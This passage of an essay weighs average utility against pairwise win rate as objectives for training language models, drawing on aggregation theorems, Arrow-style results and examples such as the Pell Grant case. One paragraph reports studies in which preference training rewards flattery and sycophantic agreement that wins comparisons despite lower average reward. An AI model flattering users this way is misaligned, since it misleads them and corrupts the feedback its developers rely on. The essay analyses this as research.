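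Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer this by starting with someone who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. To this person, giving two people 100 and 0 is exactly as good as giving them 50 each. But if each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the utilities add up to 10 in the first case and about 14 in the second, so the ranking can't be extended to lotteries and still satisfy Harsanyi's premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, if people's interests are varied enough, the extension is possible only when each person's utility is an increasing linear function of their well-being. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises and thinks the extension is possible must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. They conclude that the serious way to resist Harsanyi is to reject the premises,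 as Diamond did.

Greaves answers instead that, before decision theory, the word "well-being" may not have picked out a single numerical scale. If so, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise rather than confusing two quantities. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that a related defence by Broome and Mathias Risse identified something he and Sen had overlooked, but he does not accept it as a normative defence of utilitarianism.

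Even if these replies work, the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Two people can rank every holiday and every lottery between holidays identically, even if the holidays range from torture to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. We can't detect this difference from their choices. In the example where mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%, who are low-income students, mentioning it raises average utility. But if one unit on the students' scale were worth less than 0.4 of a unit on the other users' scale, mentioning it would lower the average.

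Rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1 avoids having to judge whose feelings are stronger. With two options, averaging the rescaled utilities gives the same result as majority rule. With more than two, it keeps some information about intensity. For the seven colleagues choosing lunch, the rescaled averages are 0.579 for the pizzeria, 0.571 for the burger bar and 0.286 for the vegan café, which had by far the highest average before rescaling. Because rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, the vegan's dislike of the other two places now counts for no more than anyone else's mild preference.

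A simpler argument for averages, which relies on neither theorem, is that a large harm to a few people can outweigh a slight benefit to many. It requires only rough comparisons between people, of the kind that doctors and courts make all the time. But it doesn't show that the average is exactly right. If one person loses 1,000 units of utility and 200,000 people gain 0.01 each, total utility rises by 1,000, but many people would still object because they think some harms are too serious for any number of tiny benefits to outweigh. Counting wins doesn't meet their objection either, since the change would win as soon as two other people gained anything.

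### The case for counting each person once

Pairwise comparison has a practical advantage, because a person can choose between two answers without putting a number on either, and nobody has to judge whether one person's gain is larger than another's. But Halpern and colleagues point out that combining conflicting judgments always means making a tradeoff between values, even if the developer regards it as statistics. In the Pell Grant example, the vote gives the same result as average utility would if each low-income student gained only as much as each of the others lost.

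Supporters of voting can reply that equal votes are meant to make decisions acceptable to people who disagree about what matters and may not trust each other's claims, not to estimate welfare. On this view, everyone is entitled to an equal say, including people who express themselves calmly or badly. The usual objection is that a permanent minority can lose every vote, even on matters that are vital to them and trivial to everyone else. Constitutions address this by putting some questions beyond majority vote. A language model can often avoid the problem by giving different users different answers.

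People also gain less by exaggerating in a vote than when they report amounts. If the high-income users claimed to lose 3 units from a mention of the grant instead of 1, the reported average would fall from +1.2 to −0.4, and they would get the result they want. In a vote between two options, a false answer can only help the option the voter dislikes. With more options, a voter can gain by lying, as under Borda, but can't give their own vote extra weight.

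This argument is about whose reports to trust, and it doesn't settle what matters. A developer could estimate the stakes from, for instance, the value of the grant, without asking the people who would benefit from overstating them. Paid annotators judging strangers' questions also have little to gain from lying, so the argument is weaker for much of today's training data than for an election.

### Is win rate the only measure grounded in the data?

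Zhang and Ranganath argue for wins from the data themselves. Their Proposition 3.3 concerns ways of scoring a model against a benchmark when the only evidence is comparisons. They call a score grounded if it meets two conditions:

1. **Preference-consistency.** With one prompt, one response from the model and one from the benchmark, the score is h(p). Here p is the probability that people prefer the model's response, and h is a strictly increasing function.
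2. **Prevalence-consistency.** If a model gives one policy's responses 70% of the time and another's 30% of the time, its score is the same 70–30 average of their scores. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of benchmarks.

The first condition sets the score of each single case, and the second makes the total score a weighted average of those scores. Since any finite set of prompts and responses is a mixture of single cases, the h-win rates are the only grounded scores.

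The theorem does not single out ordinary win rate, because it leaves the choice of h open. If a single Bradley-Terry utility fits people's choices, setting h to the logit gives average utility, up to the unit and zero point, so average utility is as well grounded as win rate. Zhang and Ranganath object, correctly, that real preferences may not fit this model, but the comparisons don't favour ordinary win rate, h(p) = p, either. They make a similar point about Nash learning, where they see no obvious reason to use only the ordinary win rate.

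The second condition is a substantive choice too. It excludes any score based on a model's worst 1% of prompts, though a developer concerned with safety might want such a score. It also weights prompts only by how common they are. Suppose two prompts are equally common, one about a medicine dose and the other about a birthday message. Model 1's response is preferred 99% of the time on the dose prompt and 1% of the time on the birthday prompt, and model 2's percentages are reversed. Every grounded score gives both models the same value, (h(0.99) + h(0.01))/2, whichever h the developer picks.

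Most people would want model 1. An objective can therefore be grounded in the data without reflecting what people want, unless the data contain everything people care about. Whitfill and Slocum start from nearly the same fact, that comparisons don't record how much each preference matters, and conclude that developers should collect different data. The two results are compatible, because Zhang and Ranganath show what a developer can measure from comparisons under their two conditions, and Whitfill and Slocum show that those measurements aren't enough to identify the model a person would choose.

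### Deriving pairwise wins from Arrow's conditions

Another theorem derives pairwise wins from principles of group choice. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person dictates the result. One of his requirements was that the group's preferences be transitive. Brandl and Brandt (2020), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, drop that requirement and let the group choose mixtures of options, such as lotteries or shares of a budget. They keep or add these assumptions:

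| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Continuity | A very small change to a mixture does not undo a strict preference |
| Convexity | If two mixtures are both better than a third, so is any blend of the two |
| Symmetry | A technical condition that lets Fishburn's utility for pairs represent the preferences |
| Pareto optimality | If nobody finds x worse than y and someone finds it better, the group prefers x |
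| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's preferences among mixtures of some options depend only on members' preferences among those mixtures |
| Anonymity | Exchanging two people's preferences changes nothing |
| Rich domain | People may hold a wide range of preferences, including opposite ones and complete indifference |

With at least four options, these assumptions can hold together only if each person compares mixtures by the most-probable-winner rule. With at least five, only one method satisfies them. Under this method, the group prefers one mixture to another when a random member, comparing a random draw from each, is more likely to prefer the draw from the first. The best mixture is a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt call the method pairwise utilitarianism because it adds 1 for each person who prefers an option and subtracts 1 for each who prefers its rival.

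In one example, 100 delegates rank four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The method gives A and B weights of 1/6 each, C a weight of 2/3, and D no weight. The final budget blends A, B and C in those proportions and spends 25% on education and 30% on health. Blending the proposals makes a random draw unnecessary, but the model leaves out diminishing returns to spending.

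Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the assumption that prevents a collective ranking from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 1/3, 1 and 0. The first option has a higher total than the second, 4/3 against 1. If the first person's utility for the second option rises to 1/2, the second option has the higher total, 3/2 against 4/3. Both people still rank these two options as they did before, so the assumption forbids the collective ranking of the two from changing.

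The first two options now compare differently with the third. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measure the intensity of a preference using a lottery over a third option, as in the holiday example, so an assumption that makes third options irrelevant rules out this measurement. Someone who thinks intensity matters will see this as a reason to reject the assumption, at least when the third option reveals how much is at stake.

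The first part of the theorem shows that no anonymous method meets all the conditions if people maximize expected utility over lotteries and can have any utilities. The theorem therefore supports pairwise wins only for groups whose members already compare lotteries by which is more likely to give the outcome they prefer. Brandl and Brandt cite Butler and Pogrebna's experiment as significant evidence that people do this, but Birnbaum reanalysed the same data and rejected the rule as a description of how people choose.

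Brandl and Brandt defend giving up transitivity by pointing out that continuity and convexity already guarantee a best choice when every mixture is available. A person with circular preferences could pick the best mixture and refuse all further trades. This is a good defense for a group dividing a budget, but it helps less when only two options are available at a time, as with a trader or a sequence of product releases.

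The objectives agree in one special case. If everyone regards each option as either acceptable (1) or unacceptable (0), an option's lead over another in votes equals its lead in total utility, because people who give both the same score add nothing to either lead. Brandl and Brandt show that when individuals and the group all maximize expected utility, only preferences of this kind satisfy the conditions. With at least four options, the method is then approval voting.

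### Equality and mistaken choices

Both objectives can fail to account for fairness. Suppose policy X gives everyone a utility of 2, while policy Y gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal and each policy wins half the comparisons, but an egalitarian prefers X. If Y instead gives 3.1 to 51% of people and 1 to the rest, it has a higher average (2.07) and wins 51% of comparisons, but X is still better under Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off.

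Prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more when it goes to someone worse off, can too. Taking the square root of each utility before averaging gives 1.41 for X and 1.39 for the improved version of Y. Prioritarians need more information than utilitarians because they must know how well off people are as well as how much they would gain, and comparisons show neither. A developer can at least look at groups separately, as *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) does by reporting a designated group's average next to the average for all individuals. But its utility score measures how well a model predicts people's preferences, so a high score doesn't show that the group is well off.

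People can also choose answers that are bad for them. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based training rewarded length, polish and flattery, sometimes without correcting factual errors. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that answers that agree with the user can win almost every comparison and still have a lower average reward than other answers. For example, suppose 95% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 5, the other 5% have a reward of −200, and every rival answer has a reward of 0. Under Bradley-Terry with β = 1, the agreeing answers win 94% of comparisons, but their average reward is −5.25.

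In that case average reward is the better guide. But it doesn't help if users like flattery every time, because the reward model then learns to score flattery highly. Collecting more votes, or asking people how much they like each answer, would only measure the same mistake more precisely.

Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont distinguish people's tastes, over which they have authority, from their factual beliefs, which don't deserve the same deference. A user's preference for a short answer is a reason to give one. But if a user prefers an answer because they wrongly think its medicine dose is safe, their choice is poor evidence of what they want, which is presumably to get better. Correcting for such errors requires someone to decide what counts as an error, and people may reasonably distrust a developer who does this too freely.

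### Three cases

The arguments have different force in different situations. In each case below, a developer is considering a change to a model.

| Case | Effect of the change | Win rate of the new version | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare catastrophic error | +0.1 on 999 prompts, −500 on one | 99.9% | −0.40 |
| Matter of taste | +1 for 60% of people, −1 for 40% | 60% | +0.20 |
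| Minority with much at stake | −1 for 80% of people, +10 for 20% | 20% | +1.20 |

The catastrophic error is the clearest case for expected utility. If one person sends all 1,000 prompts, we don't need to compare different people's utilities, give people equal say, or worry about rivals exaggerating. The argument assumes that this person's gains and losses have meaningful sizes and that their preferences should satisfy the axioms of choice under risk. The best reason to give up those axioms was that the person is in a contest, which doesn't apply to a user who wants correct answers.

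If each prompt comes from a different person, the result depends on comparing utility between people, but a rough comparison is enough. The change would be an improvement only if a unit of the harmed user's utility were worth less than a fifth as much as a unit of anyone else's.

A developer who has only comparisons can reduce the danger somewhat. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) compared models trained on an ordinary win rate with models trained on a risk-adjusted one. On 100 of the most severe unsafe prompts, the risk-adjusted models had very low win rates on fewer prompts, but on randomly chosen prompts the two were largely indistinguishable. The adjustment makes severe failures less frequent, but the score still doesn't measure how much harm each one does.

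On a matter of taste, such as whether answers should use bullet points, counting wins is the better method even for a utilitarian, provided everyone has about the same amount at stake. If each person gains or loses the same amount s, the change in average utility is s times the difference between the shares of people for and against, so a majority vote finds the option with the higher average utility. A vote is also easier than measuring how strongly people feel, and harder to distort.

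This argument favours majority voting only when there are two options. With three or more, the closest equivalent assumption is that every step from one rank to the next is an equally large difference in utility. Ranking options by average utility then gives the same order as the Borda score, which may not put the Condorcet winner first. A supporter of maximal lotteries would need a further reason to choose the Condorcet winner, such as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

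Whether a minority with much at stake should outweigh the majority depends almost entirely on how we compare utilities between people. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up utilities but doesn't supply the weights, and someone who thinks each person is entitled to one vote on every question will side with the majority. That view is hard to hold in the Pell Grant case, because missing out on money for college is plainly worse than reading an irrelevant sentence, and we can judge this without relying on students' own claims about how strongly they feel. A prioritarian has a further reason to mention the grant, since the students who gain have less to begin with.

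The answer is less clear if the minority is rich and the 10 units come from an expensive hobby. The change still raises average utility, but a prioritarian may oppose it, and the developer has to rely on the minority's own report of how much it matters to them.
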